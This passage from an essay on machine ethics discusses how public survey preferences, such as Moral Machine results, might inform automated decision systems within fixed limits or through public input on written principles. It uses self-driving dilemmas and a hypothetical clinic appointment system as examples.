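Noothigattu and colleagues go further and build a system that follows people's answers. Their main safeguard is that the system uses voting only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has not settled the matter. In Germany, this order would rule out most of their model, because the clause on personal features would leave little use for its 20 character counts beyond separating people from pets.

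### Advice to a body that decides

If a survey only advises, someone accountable can reject a result such as the one on status and give reasons. Awad and colleagues also suggest that experts who can't agree might use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker. One example is the question about minimising deaths, which the German commission left unresolved. About 80% of Moral Machine choices in the relevant dilemmas spared the larger group, and Awad and colleagues point out that a rule to spare more people would have strong public support.

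Expert bodies have biases too. Two of the German commission's 14 members were executives at Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's account of its procedure describes five plenary meetings, a session with outside experts and some test drives, but no survey of the public. A body that does commission a survey can still cite only the results it agrees with. To make this harder, it could announce beforehand which questions the survey will inform, and publish its reasons whenever it departs from the results.

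### Preferences within fixed limits

A designer can instead let survey weights decide automatically, but only within limits set on other grounds. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish between scoring options and judging whether they are permissible, which shows why a system needs both weights and limits. In their example, a moderation system deciding whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child might give removal three points and keeping it four. Keeping the photograph is then the better option, but the system needs a separate standard to tell whether either option is acceptable.

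Kim and colleagues object to an earlier proposal to use ethical rules to limit what a machine learns from observation. They argue that the proposal still commits the naturalistic fallacy if what the machine learns within those limits includes ethical norms. This objection is serious if every remaining tradeoff has a correct answer that people may get wrong. It is less serious if the limits leave only acceptable options, because a fair way of choosing among them may be enough.

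The limits also need careful drafting. Suppose the clinic forbids its system to use age, and the system gives each appointment to the patient more likely to benefit, drawing lots when patients are equal. If 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones are likely to benefit, a younger patient competing with an older one will still get the appointment 70% of the time. This complies with a ban on using age but would violate a requirement of equal access for each age group, so the clinic has to decide which rule it wants.

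If the system is forbidden to use an attribute such as status, it is safer to vary status at random in the survey and give it no weight in the system than to drop it from the survey. Respondents may infer a missing attribute from other details, such as a patient's job.

### Public input on written principles

There is no public evidence that any major AI developer sets its models' value tradeoffs from a conjoint survey. Baum and Slavkovik describe two other ways to align models with people's values: RLHF and applying principles derived from fair public deliberation.

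Asking about principles lets people say which attributes should count at all. Suppose the clinic asks 1,000 people whether its system may use age to choose between otherwise equal patients, and 70% say no. It then shows them two such patients and makes them choose, and 75% pick the younger one. At least 45% must have said no to using age and then picked the younger patient.

The clinic should give more weight to the first answer, because it concerns the rule the system will follow. But people may support a principle without noticing its drawbacks, so the clinic could show them how a month of appointments would look with and without the use of age, and then ask again.

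Principles are often too vague to run a system. "Put benefit first, but don't neglect people who have waited" does not specify how many weeks of waiting should outweigh a better chance of benefit. If the public only approves the wording, the designers will choose that number themselves. Scenario questions can help set that number once people have agreed on what should count. Voting on principles can also leave a minority on the losing side repeatedly, just as averaging weights can.
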